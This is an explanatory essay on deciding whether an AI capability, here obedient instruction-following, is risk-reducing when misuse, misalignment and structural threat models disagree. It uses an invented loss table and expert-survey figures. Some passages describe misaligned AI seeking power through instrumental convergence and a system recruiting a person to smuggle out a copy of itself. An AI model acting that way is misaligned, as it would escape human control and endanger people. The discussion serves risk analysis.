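# How to classify an AI capability when threat models disagree about it

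## What does it mean to call an AI capability risk-reducing or risk-increasing?

An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as writing software, designing proteins or carrying out instructions. Researchers, funders and governments who worry about AI catastrophes classify capabilities by how they affect that risk. A capability is risk-reducing if advancing it makes catastrophe less likely or less severe, and risk-increasing if advancing it has the opposite effect. The label matters for decisions such as which research to fund and whether to sell a finished system.

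People disagree about whether a capability reduces or increases risk, often because they picture the catastrophe differently. A threat model is an account of how AI could lead to catastrophe, including who or what causes it and by which steps. The same capability can lower risk on one threat model and raise it on another. Anyone who gives some weight to both must then reach a decision from opposite verdicts. The literature on AI risk contains little guidance on how to do this. Decision theory and moral philosophy contain more, though that work mostly addresses other problems.

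### Differential technological development

The habit of sorting technologies this way owes much to differential technological development, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper on dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom thought bans were weak because somebody will probably build any technology with large commercial potential, and with some technologies, such as self-replicating nanobots, a single breach could be fatal. But societies can influence how fast each technology develops, and sometimes the order in which technologies arrive. He therefore proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, that means developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors early, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

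The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if all of them are eventually built. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, argues that the New World would have escaped its massive pandemics if people had invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages. Bostrom may also have been too quick to dismiss bans. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, compares them to the locks on a house, which will not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. So holding a technology back remains a real option, even for someone who expects others to build it eventually.

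*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a principle for innovation policy. A summary by Sandbrink and colleagues divides technologies into four classes. Risk-increasing technologies do insidious harm or could cause a catastrophe. Safety technologies modify a risk-increasing technology so that it does less harm; Sandberg's examples include carbon capture at fossil-fuel power plants and the coded locks introduced in the 1960s to protect nuclear weapons against misuse. Defensive technologies reduce the risk from a dangerous technology without modifying it. Substitute technologies deliver similar benefits with less risk, as clean energy does. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renamed the principle and kept the classes.

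A funder who wants to speed up risk-reducing technologies must first decide which ones they are. Sandbrink and colleagues simplify this step by aiming only to reduce "a specific risk" across a range of technologies, and they offer their approach as one lens to use before a fuller assessment. Once the risk is fixed, classifying a technology can be fairly easy. Carbon capture, for example, reduces the risk from greenhouse gases, whatever its effect on other risks. Classification is harder when a decision-maker cares about several routes to catastrophe and a technology makes one less likely but another more likely.

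Nielsen collected examples of technologies that people disagree about how to classify. Many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" missile shield would be offensive in effect, even though it was meant to stop missiles, because a country that no longer fears retaliation has less reason not to strike first. Some people told Nielsen that brain–computer interfaces are obviously defensive, because they could help humans keep up with advanced AI, while others told him they are obviously offensive. Both groups rejected the suggestion of any ambiguity. Bostrom's 2002 list of risk-reducing technologies includes surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk by default. The list also includes superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), because Bostrom thought it would help to manage other dangers, including nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would agree, and he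 wonders whether people simply apply the label according to whichever danger is on their minds at the time.

In the missile case, the two sides agree about what the shield does but disagree about how a nuclear war would start. Someone who expects a surprise attack wants the shield, while someone who expects a crisis in which each country considers striking first does not. More facts about radar and interceptors would therefore not settle the disagreement.

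Other disagreements arise because a technology's effects are hard to predict. Sandberg gives the example of Pyotr Ufimtsev's work in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Soviet military censors passed it as harmless, and it later helped American engineers build a stealth bomber. He thinks risks are easier to anticipate when they follow from a defining feature of the technology, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. They are hardest to anticipate for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are many and mixed. Most of the disputed AI capabilities are general-purpose.

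*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves, since how much harm follows depends on the context in which people deploy them. For example, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that systems that find software vulnerabilities could strengthen both defenders and attackers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, instead treats the possession of dangerous capabilities as its own risk category, with examples including weapons development, deception and cyber-offence. This shorthand causes few problems for weapons development, because most threat models agree that the capability increases risk. It fails for a capability on which threat models conflict, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that experts often disagree about how capabilities translate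 into risks.

### Three threat models

Misuse is catastrophe caused by people who deliberately use AI to do harm, for example to help attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment is catastrophe caused by AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Structural catastrophe is caused by how AI changes competition, power and institutions, rather than by a single malicious user or misaligned system.

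These divisions are common, though they vary. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use all three and add a fourth, mistakes, in which an AI system does harm without knowing it. They expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering handles mistakes well, so the example below leaves them out. Under their useful test, a risk is structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019) had already counted the race between AI developers as a risk of this type. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, surveyed many such schemes and found the choice of categories fairly subjective.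 Chin also avoids the phrase "threat modeling" because it implies an attacker, and some AI risks have none. In its wider sense, the phrase covers any account of causes and steps, with or without an attacker.

Shah and colleagues warn that their risk areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out a copy of itself. Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, would drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment altogether. He argues that once AI systems act as agents, misusing one amounts to telling it to do something harmful on its own, and what follows looks much as it would if the system had chosen the aim itself. Much of the protective work is also the same, such as monitoring or detecting hidden triggers in a model.

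Ngo's point is stronger for designing safeguards than for classifying a capability, because the first step, which he sets aside, can determine the classification. Whether an obedient system is a protection or a weapon depends on whether the harmful aim starts in the system or in a person. His other example is a bigger problem for any short list of threat models. If the feared builders of bioweapons are terrorists, openly available AI models look dangerous. If they are states, which will have the models anyway, openness may help the defence. The classification can therefore change within misuse, so even three threat models are a simplification.

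### The running example: faithful instruction-following

The example capability is faithful instruction-following, meaning how reliably an AI system does what the person instructing it asks, whoever that person is. It covers only obedience, whereas developers usually train for a more complicated goal. A common one is "helpful, harmless and honest", and being harmless requires the system to refuse some requests.

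Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) contains support for all three verdicts. The paper is about AGI, meaning hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in nearly every cognitive task, but they think a milder version of the same tradeoff may hold for current systems.

Under the misalignment threat model, faithful instruction-following lowers risk. The argument rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that some means, such as power and resources, are useful for almost any end. A system with aims nobody intended would therefore have reason to acquire power and resources, and if it were capable enough it could take control from humanity. A system that reliably does what its designers or users want has no such reason, unless someone instructs it to. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine two objections. One is that extreme power may not serve a system's goals better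 than moderate power, particularly given the effort and risk of seizing it. They answer that many goals are open-ended, so more power keeps helping, and that a sufficiently superior system could seize it with little effort or risk. The other objection is that advanced AI might run on a bundle of learned habits and never maximise anything. They reply that the habits training selects for their usefulness can include seeking power. They call the argument credible but don't call it established. That is roughly enough to classify the capability, because it gives the direction of the effect under this threat model, but it leaves open how likely the threat model is to be right.

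The same capability raises risk when the threat is misuse. An operator needs control of a system to use it for a long and careful plan, whether the plan is to build a business or a dictatorship. Friederich (2023) argues that a completely aligned AGI "tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find this argument too quick, because a system that served the interests of everyone who matters morally would have nobody left to harm. But they think current practice supports Friederich's conclusion, since the same training methods that make a system follow good instructions let other people retrain it to follow bad ones. They quote the developers of one such method, constitutional AI, who concede that it makes "pernicious systems" easier to train. In their view, this tradeoff between alignment and misuse comes from present techniques and could change. There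 is less doubt about the capability in the example, because it is obedience to whoever gives the instructions, with refusals removed.

The capability slightly raises the risk of structural catastrophe. People who want to rule, or to run a dominant company without restraint, depend on officials, soldiers and employees, any of whom can refuse, leak or resign. Replacing them with obedient AI removes that check and makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write that human control over AGI would concentrate power to an unparalleled degree, and that plausibly nobody can be trusted with it. They classify this danger as misuse, whereas *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists power concentration among systemic risks, those that arise from how AI fits into social, economic and political systems. Both choices are defensible, but to avoid counting the same harm twice,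 the example counts a particular person's deliberate plan to do harm as misuse and the general weakening of checks on power as structural catastrophe. It assumes the structural effect is small because much of the structural danger, such as firms or states acting recklessly to outpace each other, would exist whether or not AI systems did as they were told.

### The loss table

The simplest comparison is between two options, advance (develop and release the capability) and hold back (withhold it). Faithful instruction-following is risk-reducing overall if advance ranks above hold back once someone has combined the verdicts from the different threat models, and risk-increasing if it ranks below. The classification is this overall judgement, not the verdict under a single threat model. A third option is audited access, in which the developer gives the capability only to operators whose identity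 it has checked and whose use it logs. Shah and colleagues describe a real measure like this, which restricts models with dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users.

All the numbers below are invented to make the conflict easy to see. None comes from published estimates of catastrophic risk, which differ widely.

| Option | Misuse (credence 0.2) | Misalignment (credence 0.4) | Structural (credence 0.4) |
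|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | 28 | 60 | 36 |
| Hold back | 8 | 76 | 32 |
| Audited access | 14 | 66 | 33 |

Each cell holds a loss, which is the probability of catastrophe times its severity, on a scale where a certain catastrophe of full severity is 1,000 points. The 60 in the first row is the loss if misalignment is the right account of the danger and developers advance the capability. The table does not distinguish a 6% probability of a catastrophe of full severity from a 12% probability of one that is half as severe, since both give 60 points.

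Each column's credence is the probability the decision-maker gives to that threat model being right. The three credences add up to 1, so the threat models are treated as mutually exclusive, and the table leaves out worlds where misuse and misalignment are both serious dangers. Shah and colleagues' warning about overlap applies here. Adding columns for combinations of threat models would complicate the arithmetic without resolving the conflict. The sum of the raw losses along a row is meaningless, because each loss is calculated on the assumption that a different threat model is right.

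Each verdict comes from comparing the first two rows within a column. Advancing the capability instead of holding it back adds 20 points under misuse, removes 16 under misalignment and adds 4 under structural catastrophe.

Holding back the capability still leaves some loss under each threat model, because the rest of AI development continues. The loss under misalignment is 76 points because developers keep building powerful systems, which follow instructions less reliably without the capability. The loss under misuse is only 8 points because, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue, systems that nobody can steer are poor tools for a catastrophe that somebody has to plan. Advancing the capability still leaves a loss of 60 points under misalignment, since systems can be more or less obedient and may disobey when it matters most.

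Audited access falls between the other two in every column. Logs and identity checks deter most malicious users but miss some, so the misuse figure is 14. Fewer people work with the more obedient systems than under full release, so the gain under misalignment is smaller, and the figure is 66. The structural figure of 33 is the most open to dispute. Auditing makes the capability harder to misuse quietly, but limiting access also means fewer people control it, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung name the concentration of powerful AI among a few actors as a danger in its own right. The example assumes that auditing nearly makes up for this concentration. Someone who doubted that would put the figure higher, possibly above the 36 for full release.

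### Dominance

A decision-maker can discard dominated options before weighing the threat models against each other. In decision theory, one option dominates another if its loss is no larger under any threat model and smaller under at least one. Nobody who accepts the figures has a reason to choose a dominated option, whatever credence they give each threat model. For example, if faithful instruction-following also made misalignment worse, holding back would dominate advancing, and a decision-maker could classify the capability as risk-increasing without weighing the threat models.

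Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look for something similar, which they call "uniform improvements". These are measures that reduce the risk of either AI takeover or misuse without increasing the other. One of their candidates is slowing the race between developers. They think social and legal measures have this property more often than technical ones, which is a reason to look for such measures before arguing about credences.

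Dominance rules out none of the three options in the table. Advance has the smallest loss under misalignment, and hold back has the smallest loss under misuse and structural catastrophe, so no other option dominates either of them. Audited access is not the best option in any column, but neither alternative dominates it, because it has a smaller loss than advance under misuse (14 against 28) and a smaller loss than hold back under misalignment (66 against 76).

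Choosing at random between advancing and holding back cannot match audited access under both misalignment and misuse. To match its loss of 66 points under misalignment, a developer would have to advance with a probability of at least 0.625, since 76 − 16 × 0.625 = 66. The misuse loss would then average at least 8 + 20 × 0.625 = 20.5 points, compared with 14 for audited access.

All three options therefore remain viable. Each accepts a larger loss under one threat model in exchange for a smaller loss under another. The decision-maker needs a rule for weighing these losses against each other, because the table alone does not provide one.

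## How likely do experts think each kind of catastrophe is?

The credences and losses in the loss table are invented. Several groups have surveyed experts about AI catastrophes, but few of their questions produce a number that could replace an invented one. People easily confuse three quantities: the credence that a threat model is right, the probability of catastrophe by the route it describes, and how much one capability changes that probability.

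The misalignment column gives a credence of 0.4. If misalignment is the right account of the danger and every catastrophe is of full severity, advancing faithful instruction-following rather than holding it back lowers the probability of catastrophe from 7.6% to 6%, a reduction of 1.6 percentage points.

How we classify a capability depends only on how it changes the likelihood of a catastrophe. Someone could be nearly certain that misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe and still have no idea whether making AI systems more obedient would reduce the risk. But surveys mostly cover how likely a catastrophe is, and very few cover how a particular capability would change that likelihood.

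### Credence in a threat model

In 2021, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett published the closest thing to a survey of credences. They asked 135 researchers to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". Of the 135, 75 replied. The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other". The median total for the three scenarios in which powerful misaligned systems took control of the future was 50%. Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

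Individual researchers' estimates varied more between scenarios than the medians do. Of the researchers, 77% gave at least one scenario 5% or less, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The medians for separate scenarios also can't be added to get the median for those scenarios combined. The medians for the three misalignment scenarios sum to at most 37.5%, but the median respondent gave the three together 50%.

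These answers give each scenario's share of the risk once a catastrophe has happened, so they aren't the kind of credences used in the loss table and can differ from them greatly. In the running example, if developers hold the capability back, multiplying the decision-maker's credence in each threat model by the loss gives 1.6 points for misuse, 30.4 for misalignment and 12.8 for structural catastrophe. If that person treated every catastrophe as fully severe, they would answer a survey like Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's with roughly 4%, 68% and 29%. Copying those answers into the table as credences would count the large loss under misalignment twice, once in the weight and once in the cell.

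Answers about where money should go are even weaker evidence of how likely people think each catastrophe is. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who lead work on risks to humanity's survival, surveyed the attendees, and 59 let them publish the answers. Of these, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to take power, for example in a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on misaligned AI takeover. The question was about changes to current spending, and at least one respondent answered according to which problems seemed most neglected, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that respondents had lost confidence in the misalignment threat model. Someone could consider misalignment the greatest danger and still think it already gets enough funding.

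### The probability of catastrophe by each route

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives the most detailed recent figures. It reports a Delphi study, led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, in which experts answered anonymously, saw one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible damage, such as the collapse of democracy.

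The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The matches below are approximate because the study's 24 categories were not designed around the three threat models. The business-as-usual figure for misalignment is the mitigated figure plus the reported 8-point fall.

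| Delphi category | Nearest threat model | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI misalignment | Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Power centralisation | Structural | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | Structural | 16.6% | 7% |

These are the experts' mean probabilities of catastrophic harm by 2030. They give little reason to rank one threat model above another, because the 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) contains the central figures for the other three. These probabilities also can't replace the losses in the running example. Each loss there is conditional on its threat model being right, whereas a Delphi figure already includes each expert's doubts about whether harm could happen by that route.

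Much lower figures appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the ninth wave of a repeated survey of the same panel. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). It defined a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period, and asked how likely AI was to cause one directly. If AI progresses slowly and is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gives a probability of 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI progresses rapidly and matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

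The institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the public at 35%. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Deliberate human weaponisation of AI ranked lower, as did transport accidents. The running example leaves out "mistakes", such as these infrastructure errors, as a less likely source of severe harm. The panel's answer is compatible with that, since an accident that kills 50 people is much less severe than a full-scale catastrophe.

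The panel's question about democracy is closer to structural catastrophe. Of the world's ten largest economies, the Economist Intelligence Unit classifies two, China and Russia, as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will be classified as authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least three will. With no assumption about the speed of progress, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian countries among the ten to stay about the same. The panel's cybercrime forecast is less drastic. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, and the median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress.

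People who work on AI risk for a living give much higher numbers. The 59 attendees of the February summit gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% to human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, with individual answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Researchers in the wider field have been less worried. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, and the median respondent gave about a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

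### Why the figures differ

The Delphi estimates look high compared with the panel's, even where the panel's question counted less deadly events. The panel's experts gave a 62% chance of a harm event by 2050 and, if one happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying these gives about a 16% chance by 2031, but this is only a rough figure because both numbers are medians. The Delphi experts gave a 21% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from weapons and cyberattacks alone, although their threshold for deaths was a million rather than 50. Both groups had the same financial threshold.

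Part of the explanation is that the Delphi study can count harm as catastrophic even if nothing happens that most people would call a catastrophe. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They also asked about harm over five years, which encourages experts to add up losses from many separate incidents. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would total $105 billion over five years even if they stayed at their 2025 level. AI is not responsible for all of those losses, but they show how a persistent problem could reach the threshold without any single disaster. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the top figures as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm that could kill millions,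 and left out the financial threshold.

The panel's definition has the opposite bias. Ten per cent of humanity is roughly 800 million people, so a war or epidemic that killed 100 million would not count. Neither would a permanent worldwide dictatorship that killed few people, so the question excludes most structural catastrophes. The Delphi study includes authoritarian lock-in and treats it as equivalent in severity to a million deaths, but acknowledges that 100 million might be a better equivalent. Expected loss is probability times severity, so this hundredfold difference in severity matters as much as a hundredfold difference in probability. Surveys of probabilities can't settle which figure is right, because that depends on how bad one thinks a dictatorship would be.

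The choice of experts also affects the estimates. The Delphi researchers recruited specialists in AI risk, partly through a public form on which people could nominate themselves, and asked them to rate only risks within their own expertise. They acknowledge that such people may be unusually worried, and that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. That may well be true for extinction-level events, but superforecasters thought the panel's smaller harm event was more likely than experts did. Selection was stronger at the February summit, where nearly everyone had already decided to devote their careers to these risks. One critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and complained that the organisers had given them widely read memos on human takeover before asking whether that risk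 needed more resources. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

Overlapping categories also make the figures harder to compare. The Delphi study's highest figure, 21.5%, is for AI that possesses dangerous capabilities, which covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and ordinary failures. An AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon would plausibly count both there and under weapons and cyberattacks. The category of competitive dynamics describes a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, so any resulting harm must come through another route. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the figures into one overall probability for this reason. Some threat models shouldn't be assessed one route at a time at all. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis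 threat model for AI*, describes a catastrophe in which several harms, such as disinformation and concentrated wealth, make one another worse. Assigning such a catastrophe to any one of them would be arbitrary.

The estimates also leave open what it means for AI to be the cause. After Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the Delphi results, commenter Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk instead of AI alone. If they would hardly change, he suggested, AI might not have increased the risks at all, and might only have become associated with them because people are building it into practically everything.

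The Forecasting Research Institute did ask its panel about catastrophes from any cause. Under rapid AI progress, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of the risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% under slow progress. Some experts who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Even if they are right, AI's involvement doesn't show that it makes catastrophe more likely, since a war fought with AI-guided weapons might have happened anyway. Grilo's objection is therefore a bigger problem for classifying a capability than for estimating how dangerous the coming decades are.

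### What an average hides

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attributed about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts. A median shows neither, and they call for different responses. More evidence might help an uncertain expert, but experts who disagree may already have the same evidence and interpret it differently.

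Experts can disagree enormously about how likely a catastrophe is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* draws on a 2022 tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. Public figures also disagree widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes estimates of the chance of "doom" of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, though the two may not mean the same thing by the word. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, gives a figure of 10% to 20% but says that any such number is a wild guess.

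Better definitions would remove only some of this disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project in which 22 people who were either concerned or sceptical about AI examined why they disagreed. The median sceptic gave existential catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 0.12%. For the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median sceptic's answer was about eight times higher, at 1%, but the median concerned participant's was 32%. Averaging the two medians would give about 16%, which is far from both.

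Averages are even less informative when people disagree about the direction of an effect. Suppose half of a panel is certain that the right threat model is misuse, the other half is certain that it is misalignment, and everyone accepts the losses in the running example. The first group would say that advancing faithful instruction-following adds 20 points, and the second would say that it removes 16. The mean would be an increase of 2 points. Although nobody on the panel believes that the capability hardly matters, a reader who saw only the mean might conclude that.

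A few very high estimates raise a mean but barely change a median, which is why the summit attendees' mean was 9 points above their median. The Delphi study reports means and the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians, so some of the difference between their figures may come from the type of average.

### The effect of one capability

Measuring the effect of a capability requires at least two forecasts, one with the capability and one without it. The clearest example concerns biological weapons. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 leading generalist forecasters, for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how that probability would change if large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind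 chatbots, had certain capabilities, and if companies and governments adopted certain safeguards.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI system could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most of the experts did not expect that before 2030, but the researchers then found that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. Most of them were badly wrong about when the capability would arrive, though this doesn't show that they were wrong about its effect on the risk.

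Another scenario is closer to the choice between advance, hold back and audited access. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, the median expert expected the annual risk to rise from 0.3% to 1.25%, or to 0.4% with safeguards. The safeguards included protection against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders. They would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. In the running example, auditing removes 14 of the 20 points that full release adds under misuse, or 70%. The comparison supports the idea that a capability's effect depends on the conditions of its release. It doesn't show that 70% is too low, because the experts' figure also relies on screening by DNA companies, which an AI developer can't bring about by auditing its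 own users.

The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure the capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasts about a randomised trial in which the research group Active Site tested whether LLMs help novices with laboratory work in molecular biology. Forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement. In the earlier study, the forecast was a fivefold increase in risk if AI matched the virologists on a troubleshooting test. The two forecasts are compatible because passing a test and helping a novice at the bench are different achievements, but a decision-maker who wanted one number for "virology skill" would get a different answer from each. The forecasters in the wet lab study gave much closer estimates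 of biological risk after they saw the original trial's results and one another's forecasts.

These figures are all changes in probability, but estimating expected losses also requires a severity. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers AI that helps lone attackers plan an attack and raises the share of science graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Another version of the report gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 additional expected deaths. Dividing the additional deaths by the change in probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic in the first version and 2 million in the second. The second version combines a smaller rise in probability with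 a higher severity, so the differences partly cancel in the expected deaths.

A conditional forecast can include the effects of more than the capability it names. When experts imagine a world in which AI matches top virologists, they probably also imagine AI being better at many other things, some dangerous and some protective. The difference between their two answers then includes all of those changes. This problem is extreme in the panel's comparison of slow and rapid progress. The median expert's estimate of the probability of catastrophe is five times as high under rapid progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. But rapid progress brings every capability at once, including obedient AI, disobedient AI and better defences, so the comparison cannot be used to classify any of them.

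The biological studies also cover only one side of a conflict like the one in the running example. They address how a capability affects misuse, which researchers can study by testing models and novices and by looking at past attacks. None of the surveys described above estimates how much the risk from misalignment would fall if systems followed instructions more reliably, or how much this would weaken the checks that officials and employees place on powerful people. Researchers could put those questions in the same form, by asking for the risk with systems as obedient as today's and again with more obedient ones, while holding other capabilities fixed. The misalignment estimates would probably be less reliable than the biological ones, since the Delphi researchers found more disagreement on risks with no historical record, including misalignment, but they would be estimates of the quantity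 that the verdict depends on.

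## What does weighting by credence and severity decide?

A familiar way to combine conflicting verdicts is to average them. Multiply an option's loss under each threat model by the credence in that threat model, and add up the results:

expected loss of an option = sum, over all threat models, of (credence × loss)

The best option is the one with the smallest expected loss. Severity needs no separate term, because the losses already include it.

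| Option | Misuse | Misalignment | Structural | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | 0.2 × 28 = 5.6 | 0.4 × 60 = 24.0 | 0.4 × 36 = 14.4 | 44.0 |
| Hold back | 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 | 0.4 × 76 = 30.4 | 0.4 × 32 = 12.8 | 44.8 |
| Audited access | 0.2 × 14 = 2.8 | 0.4 × 66 = 26.4 | 0.4 × 33 = 13.2 | 42.4 |

If developers can only advance faithful instruction-following or hold it back, this rule classifies it as risk-reducing, but advancing it lowers expected loss by only 0.8 points. If every catastrophe were of full severity, advancing it would lower the probability of catastrophe from 4.48% to 4.40%. It adds 4.0 points of expected loss through misuse and 1.6 through structural catastrophe, and removes 6.4 through misalignment. Risk rises under two of the three threat models, but the decision-maker gives misalignment twice the credence of misuse, which is just enough for the reduction in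 misalignment risk to outweigh both increases.

Audited access has the smallest expected loss, so a developer should choose it. Including it doesn't change the capability's "risk-reducing" label, because each option's expected loss depends only on its own row, and advance still ranks above hold back. But a developer who relied on the label alone and released the capability to everyone would accept 1.6 more points of expected loss than with audited access, which is twice the margin that decided the label.

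### The case for averaging

The rule uses every number in the table, so large losses count for more than small ones. The direction of each verdict is not enough to apply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella given a 60% chance of rain. Suppose staying dry without an umbrella is worth 10, carrying the umbrella is worth 5 and getting wet is worth 0. Carrying it then has an expected value of 5, against 4 for leaving it at home. If the values are 8, 4 and 2 instead, carrying it has an expected value of 4, against 4.4 for leaving it. The walker ranks the three outcomes in the same order both times, but the better choice changes.

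The main theoretical argument for the rule comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In the 1940s they proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few conditions must choose as if they were maximising expected value (or minimising expected loss) on some scale. Columbia University's *Expected-Utility Axioms (Von Neumann & Morgenstern, 1947)* lists three of these conditions:

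- Completeness: the person can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if they rank A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, they rank A at least as high as C.
- Independence, or substitution: if they rank A at least as high as B, they keep that ranking when some fixed chance of C replaces part of each.

Standard statements add continuity, the condition that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

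Independence is the most disputed condition. Suppose a developer prefers audited access to full release, then learns that a competitor may release an equivalent system next week. Independence requires the developer to keep the same preference, because the choice only matters if the competitor does not release. That seems hard to deny, but people often violate the condition. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes a famous case from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Both choices offer the same swap, an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, but people refuse it in the first and accept it in the second. Either they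 are making a mistake, or certainty has a value that the average leaves out.

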